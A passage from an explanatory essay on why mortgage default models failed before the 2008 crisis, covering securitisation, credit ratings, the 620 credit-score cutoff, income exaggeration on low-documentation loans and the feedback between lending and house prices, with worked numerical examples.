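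This is a demanding test, but the remaining error does not isolate the effect of lost soft information. The model was fitted to years when house prices were mostly rising, so it can easily underestimate defaults when prices fall. A borrower whose house gains 5 percent instead of 10 can still sell it and repay the loan, while one whose house loses 20 percent may not be able to. State averages also hide worse falls in particular towns. Rajan and colleagues think it plausible that securitisation and house prices made each other's effects worse, which their test was not designed to measure.

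### From default models to AAA ratings

Forecasts of this kind reached investors through credit ratings. When a firm securitises a pool of loans, it usually divides the claims on the pool into layers called tranches, and the lower tranches absorb losses first. Suppose a pool contains \$100 million of loans and the top tranche is worth \$80 million. The other \$20 million is the top tranche's "subordination", and investors in that tranche lose nothing until losses on the pool exceed \$20 million.

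A rating agency has to forecast how many borrowers will default before it can decide whether \$20 million of subordination is enough for an AAA rating, the highest grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used a statistical model called LEVELS. Like the models of its rivals Moody's and Fitch, it relied on hard information such as the credit score. If the forecast is too low, the subordination will be too small, and an investor who looks only at the rating will have no reason to suspect a problem.

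In November 2007 S&P raised the defaults that LEVELS predicted for no-documentation loans by about 60 percent, so that a forecast of 10 percent would become 16 percent. It also gave the credit score less weight. Rajan and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the industry's models had not allowed for the loss of soft information. By then the securitisation of subprime loans had stopped, so the correction came too late to affect loans made during the boom.

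The draft also tests whether the agencies had anticipated the problem and quietly allowed for it. If they had, pools with larger prediction errors should have had more subordination under their AAA tranches. Among pools from 2005 and 2006 in which at least 30 percent of the loans had low documentation, the relationship was weak at best. The agencies may not have known about the problem, or they may have chosen not to act. They also couldn't have foreseen the part of the error that came from the fall in house prices, so a perfect match was not to be expected.

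None of this shows that ratings changed how lenders behaved, but *Securitization, Ratings, and Credit Supply* (2019) offers a theory of how they could. Without ratings, a bank with good loans can prove their quality by keeping a share of them, since a bank with bad loans would rather sell them all. Keeping loans is expensive, so banks make fewer of them and set their standards higher than is best for society. With informative ratings, banks with good loans no longer fully set themselves apart. A bank with less need to keep its loans therefore seems to have less reason to be strict about them.

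If this is right, forecasts helped to cause the change in lending that they failed to register, and the failure was reflexive in the strict sense. This is hard to confirm from the mortgage data, because ratings and securitisation spread together. Rajan and colleagues faced a similar problem in their tests. They had no figures on how much each lender securitised, only a share for the whole market, which rose in most years along with house prices and many other things.

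### The cutoff at 620

A better test would compare borrowers who are alike except in how easily a lender can sell their loans. Benjamin Keys and Tanmoy Mukherjee, working with Seru and Vig, thought they had found one at a credit score of 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had cautioned lenders in their guidelines about applicants below this score since the mid-1990s, and the cutoff became a rule of thumb in the market for loans. An applicant who scores 621 is hardly different from one who scores 619, but a loan to the first is easier to sell.

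Keys and his colleagues found that defaults jumped as scores passed 620, so borrowers just above the line defaulted more often than those just below it. If selling loans had no effect on how carefully lenders checked applicants, defaults should have fallen slightly, because borrowers with higher scores looked a little safer. The researchers concluded that lenders had checked applicants below the line more carefully because they were more likely to have to keep those loans.

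The economists Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman accept that lenders checked less above the cutoff, but they think the reason had nothing to do with selling loans. Suppose a closer look at any applicant costs a lender \$200. It prevents an average of \$350 in losses for an applicant with a score of 580, but only \$50 for one with a score of 660. At some score in between, the saving equals the cost, and a sensible lender looks closely only at applicants below that score. Defaults will then jump at the cutoff even if the lender keeps every loan it makes.

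Freddie Mac's 1995 advice to examine applicants below 620 is the most direct support for this reading, but the dispute is hard to settle because Freddie Mac also bought loans. Lenders could therefore take its advice as a sign of which loans would be easy to sell. Separating the two explanations would require a group of lenders who could sell loans on either side of 620 equally easily. If defaults still jumped at 620 among those lenders, the cause would have to be something other than ease of sale.

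Under both explanations, the loan records are misleading in the way Bisenius feared. Bubb and Kaufman's explanation is closer to a reflexive failure. They argue that lenders skipped the extra check because the score predicted that an applicant was safe enough, and that this made applicants just above the cutoff riskier than those just below it. But this doesn't explain why default models got so much worse between 2001 and 2006, because lenders had been using the cutoff since the 1990s.

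### One bank's sold and unsold loans

Keys and his colleagues had data only on loans that lenders had securitised. For *Securitization and Loan Performance* (2014), Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil obtained the complete records of a large national mortgage bank, covering all 721,767 loans it funded between January 2004 and February 2008. The bank sold 89 percent of the loans. The records contain everything the bank wrote down about each borrower, so researchers can use them to examine whether lenders relaxed the standards they recorded or the checks they did not record.

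The answer depended on the credit score. Delinquency jumped at 620, and the jump stayed as large or grew when Jiang and colleagues controlled for every recorded characteristic of the borrower and the loan. At that score, the bank had stopped collecting information that is hard to write down. Delinquency also jumped at 660, another common dividing line, but that jump became insignificant with the same controls. There the bank had loosened standards that were recorded in its files, so a default model with access to those files could have picked up the added risk.

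Jiang and colleagues then compared the loans that the bank sold with the ones it kept, and found that the sold loans had a lower delinquency rate. If lenders had been using what they knew to sell their worst loans to investors, the sold loans should have done worse. The same would follow from the theory of Rajan and colleagues, in which a lender that could choose would keep its best loans.

The delay between making a loan and selling it explains most of this difference. Private investors often bought loans months after the bank made them. By then they could see whether the borrower was paying, how similar loans were doing, and whether prices or jobs were falling in the neighbourhood. They typically asked for a random sample of 5 to 10 percent of the loans offered, and some also asked to see the worst ones. They could negotiate a right to return loans that went delinquent within the first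 three or four months.

A bank can check less carefully and still sell better loans than it keeps. In an invented example, 8 percent of a bank's loans go bad when it checks carefully and 12 percent when it doesn't. Without careful checks, it makes 1,000 loans, of which 120 go bad. Investors pick 900 of them, and 99 of those go bad, a rate of 11 percent. Of the 100 loans the bank keeps, 21 go bad. Investors do much better than the bank, but worse than they would have done if the bank had checked carefully.

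According to Jiang and colleagues, loans with unverified incomes hurt this bank more than they hurt the investors who bought its loans. This makes it harder to believe that lenders knew how bad their loans were and simply passed them on. Perhaps the bank's managers cared more about fees and growth than about later losses. Or perhaps they also believed the loans were safe, in which case the forecasts misled the lenders as well as the investors.

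The bank was an atypical lender that relied heavily on brokers, made a higher share of low-documentation loans than the market as a whole, and increased its lending by 50 percent a year from 2004 to 2006. By early 2009, 28 percent of the loans in the study were delinquent.

### Default models after 2008

Private securitisation of mortgages collapsed around 2008 and remained insignificant for the next decade. If it was the main reason that default models failed, models of later loans should have worked better. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020), a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, Kiefer and Mayock tested this on loans from 2004 to 2016. Their data cover borrowers of every credit quality and include loans that lenders kept as well as those that went into private securities or to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

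Kiefer and Mayock fitted models to loans from some years and used them to predict serious delinquency in loans from other years. They tried logistic regression, which lenders traditionally use, and a random forest, a machine learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate outside the years they were trained on, including after 2008. Kiefer and Mayock therefore call an explanation based on private securitisation "unsatisfying". They also doubt that results from privately securitised loans, most of them subprime or Alt-A, apply to the mortgage market after the crisis.

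Their criticism limits what the earlier study can explain but doesn't refute it. Rajan and colleagues found that the model predicted too few defaults and that its errors were worst where soft information should matter most. Evidence that models are often unstable doesn't explain that pattern. Lenders also continued to sell mortgages after 2008, mainly through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and government guarantee programs, so data from the later years can't show what happens when lenders keep their loans.

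Kiefer and Mayock's own explanation concerns what happens to borrowers after they get the loan. A credit score or a loan-to-value ratio predicts default only because it is related to later events, such as a lost job or a fall in the value of the house. Using a long-running survey of American households, they find that these relationships change over time. The loan files of two similar borrowers with small down payments, one in 2003 and one in 2006, would look the same, but the first borrower's house was about to gain value and the second's was about to lose it.

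This kind of failure can happen even if lenders don't change how they check applicants. It may also be easier to reduce, since a forecaster can at least include data from both good and bad years. When Kiefer and Mayock did this, the logistic regressions generally became more stable, but the random forest hardly improved.

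## How borrowers and brokers responded to unchecked income

When lenders stopped asking for proof of income, borrowers and the brokers who arranged loans for a commission responded in two ways. One is adverse selection, in which the people who choose a loan without documents are worse risks than others who look the same on paper. The other is falsification, in which a borrower or broker reports a false income. A default model estimates the relationship between income and default from loans whose incomes were checked, and either response makes that estimate unreliable for loans without proof of income.

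Adverse selection can make a model's default forecasts wrong even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each earn \$6,000 a month. Of these, 900 have ordinary expenses and default at a rate of 2 percent. The other 100 send large sums to relatives every month, which their bank statements would show, and default at a rate of 22 percent. Together they produce 40 defaults, or 4 percent. The lender then offers a loan without documents at a slightly higher interest rate. It attracts 60 of the borrowers with heavy expenses and 140 of the others, who dislike paperwork. These 200 loans produce 16 defaults, or 8 percent, while the rate among the remaining 800 borrowers falls to 3 percent. A model that uses only income predicts 4 percent for both groups.

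The total is still 40 defaults, so this sorting redistributes the risk without adding to it. The total rises if the lender also gives the new loan to people it used to refuse.

Falsification raises a borrower's stated income but leaves their actual income the same. Suppose 1,000 borrowers earn \$6,000 a month and 40 of them default, while another 1,000 earn \$4,000 and 100 of them default. The lender then stops checking income, and 300 of the lower earners claim \$6,000 to qualify for bigger loans. These 300 are the most financially stretched of their group, and 60 of them would have defaulted anyway, out of the group's 100 defaults. With the bigger loans, 90 of them default.

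| Stated monthly income | Default rate when the lender checks | Default rate when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| \$6,000 | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 130 of 1,300 (10.0%) |
| \$4,000 | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 40 of 700 (5.7%) |

A higher stated income used to go with fewer defaults and now goes with more, although a higher true income still protects borrowers from default as much as before.

### A gap that the loan files did not explain

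Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, looked for both responses at the national mortgage bank whose sold and unsold loans they had compared. About 70 percent of its loans had low documentation. They divided the loans into six groups, by documentation and by who arranged them: the bank, "correspondents" (brokers who worked almost exclusively with the bank) or independent brokers. They counted a loan as delinquent if, by January 2009, the borrower was at least 60 days behind on payments or in a worse position.

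| Arranged by | Delinquent, full documentation | Delinquent, low documentation | Gap explained by recorded facts | Gap left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 13.2% | 18.0% | 0.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Correspondents | 18.9% | 29.3% | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| Independent brokers | 24.6% | 33.1% | −0.4 | 8.2 |

The last two columns are model estimates, so they don't add up exactly to the difference between the delinquency rates. Jiang and colleagues fitted one model to fully documented loans ($F$) and another to low-documentation loans ($L$). Let $p_m(g)$ be the average delinquency rate that the model fitted to group $m$ predicts for the loans in group $g$. The gap is then

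$$p_L(L) - p_F(F) = \big[p_F(L) - p_F(F)\big] + \big[p_L(L) - p_F(L)\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference we would expect from the borrowers' recorded characteristics, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three kinds of arranger. The second is the prediction error from applying the full-documentation model to low-documentation loans, and it accounts for nearly the whole gap.

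Loans from independent brokers were riskier than the bank's own, but recorded characteristics explain about three quarters of the gap, so a default model could have allowed for most of the added risk. Borrowers who chose low documentation, by contrast, tended to have high credit scores and large down payments.

The unexplained gap could come from adverse selection, falsification or the bank's loss of soft information, and the decomposition can't separate them. The income figures are more informative. Among loans from independent brokers, the study's coefficients associate doubling the income with a delinquency rate about 1.1 percentage points lower on a fully documented loan but about 1 point higher on a low-documentation loan, other things equal. This is the same reversal as in the invented example. In an earlier draft, *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2009), the three economists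 used four groups instead of six and found that their model's predictive power was about 50 percent higher for fully documented loans than for the others.

### Estimates of how much borrowers exaggerated

Nobody recorded the true incomes of low-documentation borrowers, so Jiang and colleagues estimated them. They used the bank's fully documented borrowers to fit a formula that predicts income from a borrower's credit score, age, sex and race, local income, local unemployment and the year. They then applied it to the low-documentation borrowers, leaving out the self-employed. On average, these borrowers stated an income 28.7 percent above the prediction, a difference of \$1,830 a month. The median excess was 20 percent.

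This method treats stated income above the prediction as exaggeration, which is right only if borrowers who don't document their income actually earn no more than similar borrowers who do. That seems plausible, because someone with a high income usually gains by proving it. But the formula explains only 7 percent of the variation in income, so it can't show whether a particular borrower exaggerated or really earns far more than predicted.

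The delinquency records make it less likely that the excess was real income. If it were, borrowers with more of it should have been safer, but only fully documented borrowers were, and only slightly. Among low-documentation loans from independent brokers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the excess is associated with a delinquency rate 1.4 percentage points higher when loan terms are held constant, and 4.0 points higher when they are not. The larger figure is about half the gap in delinquency rates between these brokers' full- and low-documentation loans. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from loan size, because people who claimed higher incomes could borrow more. For loans from the bank and its correspondents, the excess predicts delinquency only when loan terms are not held constant.

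LaCour-Little and Yang chose a simpler benchmark, the median household income of the borrower's metropolitan area. The Bear Stearns files gave no incomes, so they calculated them from the payment and the debt-to-income ratio: a payment of \$1,800 at a ratio of 30 percent implies an income of \$6,000. Borrowers on stated-income loans had higher incomes relative to the local median than fully documented borrowers did, and the higher their income-to-median ratio, the more often they defaulted. They suggest that lenders could have reduced defaults by refusing applicants whose incomes were too far above the local level. However, default also rose with the income-to-median ratio among fully documented borrowers, though less steeply, so the ratio must reflect something besides lying.

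### Wage earners who could have proved their income

The best evidence on who exaggerated their income comes from New Century, a subprime lender that went bankrupt in 2007. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* (Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida, 2015) covers 458,872 loans that brokers arranged for New Century between 1998 and 2005. It separates wage earners from the self-employed because the self-employed have to do much more to prove their income. A wage earner needs two years of W-2 forms, the annual earnings statements that employers issue, and some recent payslips. A self-employed borrower needs full tax returns, business accounts and months of bank statements, and may have to explain individual deposits in writing.

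A self-employed person who doesn't document their income may just be avoiding the paperwork. A wage earner who pays a higher interest rate to avoid handing over a payslip probably has another reason. If the extra defaults came only from lenders knowing less about their borrowers, low documentation should have raised defaults about equally in both groups. It should have raised them more among wage earners if people chose these loans because they had something to hide.

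About 80 percent of self-employed borrowers and 30 percent of wage earners took low-documentation loans. Other things equal, such a loan raised the chance of falling 60 days behind within two years by about 0.5 percentage points for the self-employed (a relative increase of about 10 percent) and 1.2 percentage points for wage earners (about 26 percent). Wage earners also took more of these loans in total, so on these figures they account for roughly three quarters of the added defaults.

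The self-employed are not a perfect control group, because they differ from wage earners in other ways. Ambrose and colleagues think the self-employed had a stronger reason to be careful, because they would need this kind of loan again. In July 2006 New Century would lend 85 percent of a house's value, without proof of income, to a borrower with a credit score of 660 and only one recent late payment. If the borrower then fell 60 days behind, New Century could move them to a lower grade, where it did not offer a stated-income loan of that size. A wage earner in this position could produce payslips and apply for a fully documented loan. A self-employed borrower often could not, and so had more to lose by borrowing too much.

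New Century recorded the borrower's job title on some applications, so people in the same job can be compared. Wage-earning managers who supplied documents earned an average of \$5,563 a month, while those without documents claimed \$6,720. Letter carriers with documents earned about \$60,000 a year, and those without claimed about \$103,000. Incomes on low-documentation loans were 28 percent higher on average across 313 wage-earning job titles, but there was no difference across 55 self-employed titles. When Ambrose and colleagues also controlled for location, credit score, age and similar factors, the gap for wage earners fell to about 13 percent.

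The result for the self-employed is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Those who supplied documents were presumably people whose tax returns showed enough income to qualify, so borrowers without documents could exaggerate up to that high level and still appear honest. The default data also stop in early 2007, before most of these borrowers saw a serious fall in house prices, so the study can't show how much the exaggeration cost in the crash.

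### Borrowers or brokers

Ambrose and colleagues conclude that borrowers were mainly responsible for the false figures, though they don't claim that lenders and brokers were unaware. Testimony from inside the industry suggests that brokers and loan officers played a larger part. Herndon (2017), in *Liar's Loans, Mortgage Fraud, and the Great Recession*, quotes a loan officer at the lender Ameriquest who recalled that borrowers were uncomfortable signing a letter that stated their income. He said staff sometimes filled in the letter later. Herndon also cites an FBI study in which 80 percent of mortgage fraud cases involved industry insiders, although the cases that reach the FBI may not be typical.

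The comparison across arrangers also suggests that brokers played a part. Exaggeration was associated with more delinquency on loans from independent brokers than on the bank's own loans, and independent brokers had the least reason to worry about how a loan turned out. New Century's records can't be used to test this, because every loan in the study came through a broker. They are evidence against the idea that brokers inflated every borrower's income, since self-employed borrowers also came through brokers and show no excess.

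### What lenders charged for the risk

New Century's managers had noticed that wage earners who applied without proof of income were riskier. The company's July 2006 price list added 0.30 percentage points to their interest rate. New Century was slightly more likely to reject wage earners who applied without proof than those with it, while the opposite was true for the self-employed. But Ambrose and colleagues found no sign that the company charged more to the particular borrowers whose incomes looked most exaggerated.

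The bank in the other study charged about 0.24 percentage points more interest on a fixed-rate loan with low documentation, or \$46 a month on a loan of median size. Other things equal, low-documentation loans had a delinquency rate 9.4 percentage points higher. On 100 such loans, the premium brings in about \$55,000 a year, or less than \$6,000 per additional delinquent loan. In Herndon's data, a foreclosure on a low-documentation loan cost investors an average of \$176,000. LaCour-Little and Yang cite an earlier study of loans from 2004 and 2005 that found a premium of 0.16 percentage points among subprime loans and a discount of 0.07 percentage points among prime ones.

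Jiang and colleagues suggest that lenders had little evidence that low-documentation loans were riskier. While overall delinquency was low, these loans didn't look much worse than others, and the difference became large only in 2007. Borrowers had therefore been responding to the missing checks for years before lenders had clear evidence in their loan records for charging more. Even after July 2007, the bank's premium on fixed-rate loans was only 0.30 points.

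### False incomes in the national data

The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi compared the incomes on mortgage applications, which lenders report to the federal government, with the incomes that residents of the same zip codes reported on their tax returns. From 2002 to 2005, incomes on the applications grew much faster than incomes on the tax returns, which had not happened in earlier periods. The difference was largest where subprime lending had grown most, and Mian and Sufi attribute it to false statements on the applications.

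Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino object that people who buy homes in a zip code may not resemble the people who already live there. Suppose residents earn \$50,000 on average throughout the period, while the average income of buyers rises from \$60,000 in 2002 to \$75,000 in 2005 as the area becomes fashionable. Average income on mortgage applications would rise by 25 percent and average income on tax returns would hardly change, even if every applicant reported their income truthfully.

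The job-title evidence avoids this objection because it compares letter carriers with other letter carriers. It is strong evidence that borrowers exaggerated, but it doesn't show that exaggeration explains most of the gap in the national figures. Low-documentation loans to wage earners made up about a quarter of New Century's loans, so exaggerating those incomes by 13 percent would have raised the average income across all its loans by only about 3 percent. The distortion would have been much larger at the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied, where low-documentation loans were far more common and the estimated exaggeration was more than twice as great. Ambrose and colleagues also found that within a metropolitan area, wage earners' low-documentation loans made up a larger share of lending in poorer zip codes. That fits Mian and Sufi's account, but it doesn't show how much borrowers there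 exaggerated their incomes.

The dispute affects any default model that uses these incomes. If a borrower earns \$5,000 a month but claims \$6,000, a payment of \$1,800 appears in the data as 30 percent of income when it is actually 36 percent. An analyst who trusts the reported incomes will underestimate how large borrowers' payments were relative to what they earned.

### How much of the losses to blame on missing documents

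In a working paper published by a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, Herndon estimates the foreclosure losses from low-documentation loans. His data cover loans in private securities for which Wells Fargo acted as trustee, nearly 40 percent of that market in 2007. Low-documentation loans produced about 70 percent of the losses from foreclosure between 2007 and 2012. Scaled up to all private mortgage securities, their share comes to \$345 billion of \$500 billion in losses.

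The 70 percent figure largely reflects the number and size of low-documentation loans. They made up 58 percent of the loans in the data at the end of 2007 and were larger on average. At the average loan sizes in Herndon's comparison, they would have produced about 62 percent of the losses even if they had lost the same share of their balances as other loans.

Herndon's estimate of "excess" losses is more informative. These are losses beyond what investors would have expected if the information they received about the loans had been accurate. He classifies 36 percent of the losses on low-documentation loans as excess, about \$125 billion across the market, and attributes them to fraud.

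But the data don't record which loans were fraudulent. Herndon compares low-documentation loans with fully documented ones, adjusting for credit score, loan-to-value ratio, loan type, zip code and year, and counts the remaining difference in losses as excess. A truthful borrower with heavy hidden expenses therefore adds to the total just as a liar does, and so does a borrower whom a loan officer would have turned down after a few questions. Herndon replies that the sales documents described reduced documentation as a privilege for low-risk borrowers, so any extra risk contradicts what the sellers told investors. This is a good reason to call the losses excess from an investor's point of view, but it doesn't show that false incomes caused them.

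The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Some fully documented loans contained false information too, which would make the difference look too small. Herndon therefore removed the fully documented loans of 25 firms whose practices two lawsuits described as fraudulent, which raised the estimated excess from about \$4,300 to \$6,600 per loan per year. But he kept the same firms' low-documentation loans, so part of the difference may come from comparing worse lenders with better ones. The estimate could instead be too low if the adjustments don't fully allow for low-documentation borrowers' better credit scores and larger down payments.

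### Whether borrowers also manipulated their credit scores

A stated income is easy to falsify because the borrower supplies it. A credit score comes from other lenders' reports, but a borrower can raise it temporarily, for example by paying off a credit card just before applying. If many people had done this, it would help explain why default models failed. Rajan and colleagues tested this explanation and found evidence against it. Scores dropped soon after the loan more often among high scorers, for whom the models had been more accurate.

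The results from the national mortgage bank support the same conclusion, although Jiang and colleagues assumed that the scores were genuine when they estimated incomes. In their delinquency models, the coefficient on the credit score is between −0.007 and −0.009 in all six groups, while the coefficient on income is negative for fully documented loans and zero or positive for the rest. Rajan and colleagues' test would not detect a borrower who kept a score artificially high for years. But scores did not predict delinquency much less well for borrowers without full documentation, as they should have if this had been common among them.

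## How lending moved the house prices that default forecasts depended on

Borrowers with exaggerated incomes could still repay their loans while house prices were rising. Someone who lost their job could sell a house that had gained value and repay the loan. They could also refinance, taking out a larger loan to pay off the old one and living on the difference for a while. Few borrowers who owed more than their house was worth could do either.

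Default records therefore depended on house prices, which depended partly on lending. When lenders relax their standards, more people can buy a house and others can pay more for one, so prices rise. Rising prices let troubled borrowers sell or refinance, so fewer loans default. Lenders and investors take the low default rate as evidence that the relaxed standards are safe, and lenders relax them again. Two studies from 2012, cited by Gelain, Lansing and Natvik, give some direct evidence for this last step. They found that past price rises in an area led to higher loan approval rates there.

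Refinancing made the records look even better. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues point out that a borrower may refinance several times before defaulting, and that every lender except the last sees a loan repaid in full. For example, a borrower might buy a house in 2002, get into trouble, refinance in 2004 and 2005, and lose the house in 2007. The first two loans were repaid only because another lender took over the debt. Data on loans would show three loans and one default, while data on owners would show one owner and one foreclosure.

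By 2005 mortgage securities had an excellent record. S&P later upgraded 22.4 percent of those it had rated AA between 1978 and 2004, and downgraded only 3.6 percent. Analysts at the large investment banks described subprime lending as a success story, with stronger lenders, higher credit scores and better models than in the 1990s. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that each round of weaker standards may have made investors more comfortable.

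### A worked example

Suppose that the default rate on a certain kind of loan is

$$\text{default rate} = 12\% - 0.8 \times \text{annual house price growth}.$$

Suppose also that prices grow 5 percent a year when lending volume is steady, and that every 4 percent of growth in lending adds one percentage point to price growth.

| Change in lending over the year | House price growth | Default rate |
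|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8% |
| Up 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Down 60% | −10% | 20% |

Defaults stay at 4 percent only while lenders increase their lending by 20 percent every year. If they lend the same amount as the year before, defaults rise to 8 percent. If lenders respond to that rise by cutting lending by 60 percent, they push house prices down by 10 percent, and defaults reach 20 percent. Foreclosures can push prices down further by putting more houses up for sale.

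The formula relating defaults to house prices stays correct in this example, unlike in the earlier ones, where the relationship between a borrower's characteristics and default changed when the loan officer stopped her calls. An analyst who knows the formula exactly can still be badly wrong, because the forecast also needs a figure for price growth. Even an analyst who thinks 10 percent growth can't last and assumes 5 percent predicts fewer than half of the defaults that follow the cut in lending.

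Easier lending can also make defaults more sensitive to prices. After a 10 percent fall in prices, a buyer who put nothing down owes more than the house is worth, while a buyer who put down 20 percent still owes less. Suppose loans with small down payments have a default rate of 16 percent minus 1.2 times price growth. When prices grow by 10 percent, 4 percent of these loans default, the same as the other loans. When prices fall by 10 percent, 28 percent of them default, compared with 20 percent of the other loans.

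Records of actual subprime loans show a similar pattern. Gerardi and colleagues compared the share of loans that defaulted within 12 months. Until the last years of the boom, loans that covered at least 90 percent of the house's value, or came with a second mortgage, defaulted about as often as other loans, and loans with incomplete documentation defaulted about as often as fully documented ones. Both kinds then defaulted much more often, and defaults rose most sharply on loans that combined the two features. Loans with both had grown from almost nothing in 2001 to nearly 20 percent of new subprime loans by the end of 2006.

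### Why lenders did not see their own effect

In the worked example, if a lender with 1 percent of the market expands by 20 percent and no other lender does, total lending grows by 0.2 percent and house price growth rises by 0.05 percentage points. The lender's default rate falls by 0.04 points, or one loan in 2,500, which is too small a change for it to detect amid normal variation. If every lender expands by 20 percent, the default rate falls by 4 points, and each lender sees a large improvement that seems unrelated to its own decisions.

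Even a lender that understood the feedback between lending and house prices would have had little reason to hold back. It would lose a sixth of its potential business and hardly slow price growth, and nearly all of the benefit would go to its competitors' borrowers. A small lender could therefore reasonably treat house prices as outside its control, although lenders as a group do affect them. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether lending standards moved prices, but they assume that no individual participant felt able to move them.

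This reasoning is less convincing for the biggest lenders. Bremus, Krause and Noth (2017) find that changes in mortgage lending at individual banks can move house prices, and that the effect is stronger in markets with large lenders. In the example, a lender with 15 percent of the market would lower its own default rate by 0.6 points by expanding. It might notice such a change, but it would still have trouble telling how much of the change its own lending had caused.

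### Evidence that credit moved prices

House prices rose fastest in places where lending grew fastest, but this doesn't show that the lending raised prices. People in a prosperous town want bigger mortgages, and lenders may prefer to lend where they expect prices to rise. Economists therefore look for changes in lending that have nothing to do with local demand for houses.

Favara and Imbs (2015), in *Credit Supply and the Price of Housing*, studied the removal of restrictions on banks opening branches across state lines between 1994 and 2005. Banks freed to expand made more mortgages, while lending didn't increase in comparison samples that the reforms should not have affected. Higher demand for credit should have increased lending by all lenders. House prices rose as a result of the extra lending, but rose less where building was easy and more new houses went up. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016),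 in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, report that this expansion in lending can explain between a third and a half of the rise in house prices from 1994 to 2005.

Di Maggio and Kermani's study covers more of the loop because it measures defaults as well as prices. From 1999, some states passed laws against predatory lending, which restricted the terms lenders could offer riskier borrowers. In January 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from these laws, while mortgage brokers, state banks and independent lenders still had to comply. The exemption should have increased lending most in counties covered by such a law where national banks already made a large share of the loans.

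Before 2004, lending and house prices had followed similar paths in these counties and in others. After that, annual lending rose by at least 11 percent more in the counties with the most national bank lending than in those with the least. Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that a 10 percent increase in lending raised annual house price growth by 3.3 percentage points, which added up to about 10 percent over the boom. In states without these laws, where the exemption changed nothing, counties with many national banks showed no such effect.

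The extra lending first lowered delinquencies and then raised them. From 2004 to 2006, it reduced the share of borrowers at least 90 days late by about 0.4 percentage points, or 30 percent of the average rate. From 2008 to 2010, it raised the share by about 1.5 points, also around 30 percent of the average because delinquencies were much more common by then. An analyst who examined these counties in 2006 would have found that relaxing the rules had apparently made loans safer. The estimate for the bust shows that the same counties suffered more, but it is less secure than the estimate for the boom because it isn't based on a rule change during those years.

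Di Maggio and Kermani calculate that the lending caused by the exemption explains 20 to 30 percent of the rise in house prices. Adelino, Schoar and Severino, in *Credit Supply and House Prices*, find a much smaller effect. They studied houses that became eligible for cheaper loans when the government raised the limit on the size of mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy. Eligibility increased a house's value by \$1.16 per square foot, about 0.5 percent of the average price. Buyers of these houses could already borrow at a slightly higher interest rate, so the effect could be much larger when lenders offer mortgages to people who could not previously get one.

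The kind of credit also seems to matter. Li (2024), in *Household Leverage Cycle Around the Great Recession*, attributes a stronger boom and bust in local house prices to loans that private firms securitised, not to those that went through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

In *What Drove the 2003–2006 House Price Boom and Subsequent Collapse?*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2018) tested the competing explanations together. They measured four signs of easy credit and three signs of speculation in each zip code in 2002, then checked which predicted price rises from 2003 to 2006 and price falls from 2007 to 2010. They compared zip codes within the same metropolitan area so that a boom in the local economy would not distort the results.

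Two of the credit measures predicted both the rise and the fall in house prices: the share of loans from subprime lenders and the share from lenders with a record of misreporting facts about their loans. None of the speculation measures did. The share of buyers who did not plan to live in the house predicted only the rise, second-home purchases by out-of-town buyers predicted only the fall, and past price growth predicted neither. In zip codes with almost no lending from the worst firms and no sign of false incomes, prices rose modestly and then hardly fell.

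Subprime lenders may have chosen neighbourhoods where they expected prices to rise. To test this, Griffin and colleagues looked at places where builders could easily add houses, so people had little reason to expect rapid price growth. Subprime lending still predicted more house sales there, and larger price falls after 2006, but it did not predict faster price growth during the boom.

However, the comparison can't rule out general optimism as a cause. If people across a whole metropolitan area start to believe houses are a good investment, prices rise in all of its zip codes and the comparison doesn't detect the effect. Optimism is also harder to measure than subprime lending, as Griffin and colleagues acknowledge. Griffin has a financial interest in the subject because he owns firms that consult on mortgage fraud, one of which was involved in lawsuits against banks.

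### The case for shared optimism

On the rival account, lending increased because borrowers, lenders and investors all expected house prices to keep rising. Loose standards would then be more a result of the boom than its cause.

Gerardi and colleagues support this view with reports that analysts at five large banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. They split the growth in foreclosures $f$ into two parts, where $p$ is the level of house prices and $t$ is time:

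$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}.$$

Analysts could have been wrong about either how strongly foreclosures respond to prices or how fast prices change.

Analysts mostly understood how defaults depended on house prices. In April 2006 one bank pointed to Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 percent since borrowers took out their loans and 20 percent of the loans were delinquent. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 88 percent and 2 percent of the loans were delinquent. The bank's estimates imply that a 20 percent fall in prices, which is roughly what later happened, would raise the delinquency rate to 35 percent. The actual rate for a comparable set of loans was 39 percent.

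They went wrong on the second part. In August 2005 another bank gave probabilities for five paths of house prices.

| Scenario | Annual house price growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | Slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. The bank had calculated that investors would lose 17.1 percent of the money lent in a meltdown, and by 2008 the market expected losses of 17 to 22 percent. But the bank had given the meltdown a probability of only 5 percent, so the scenario added less than one percentage point to the expected loss. With a probability of 50 percent, it would have added more than 8 points.

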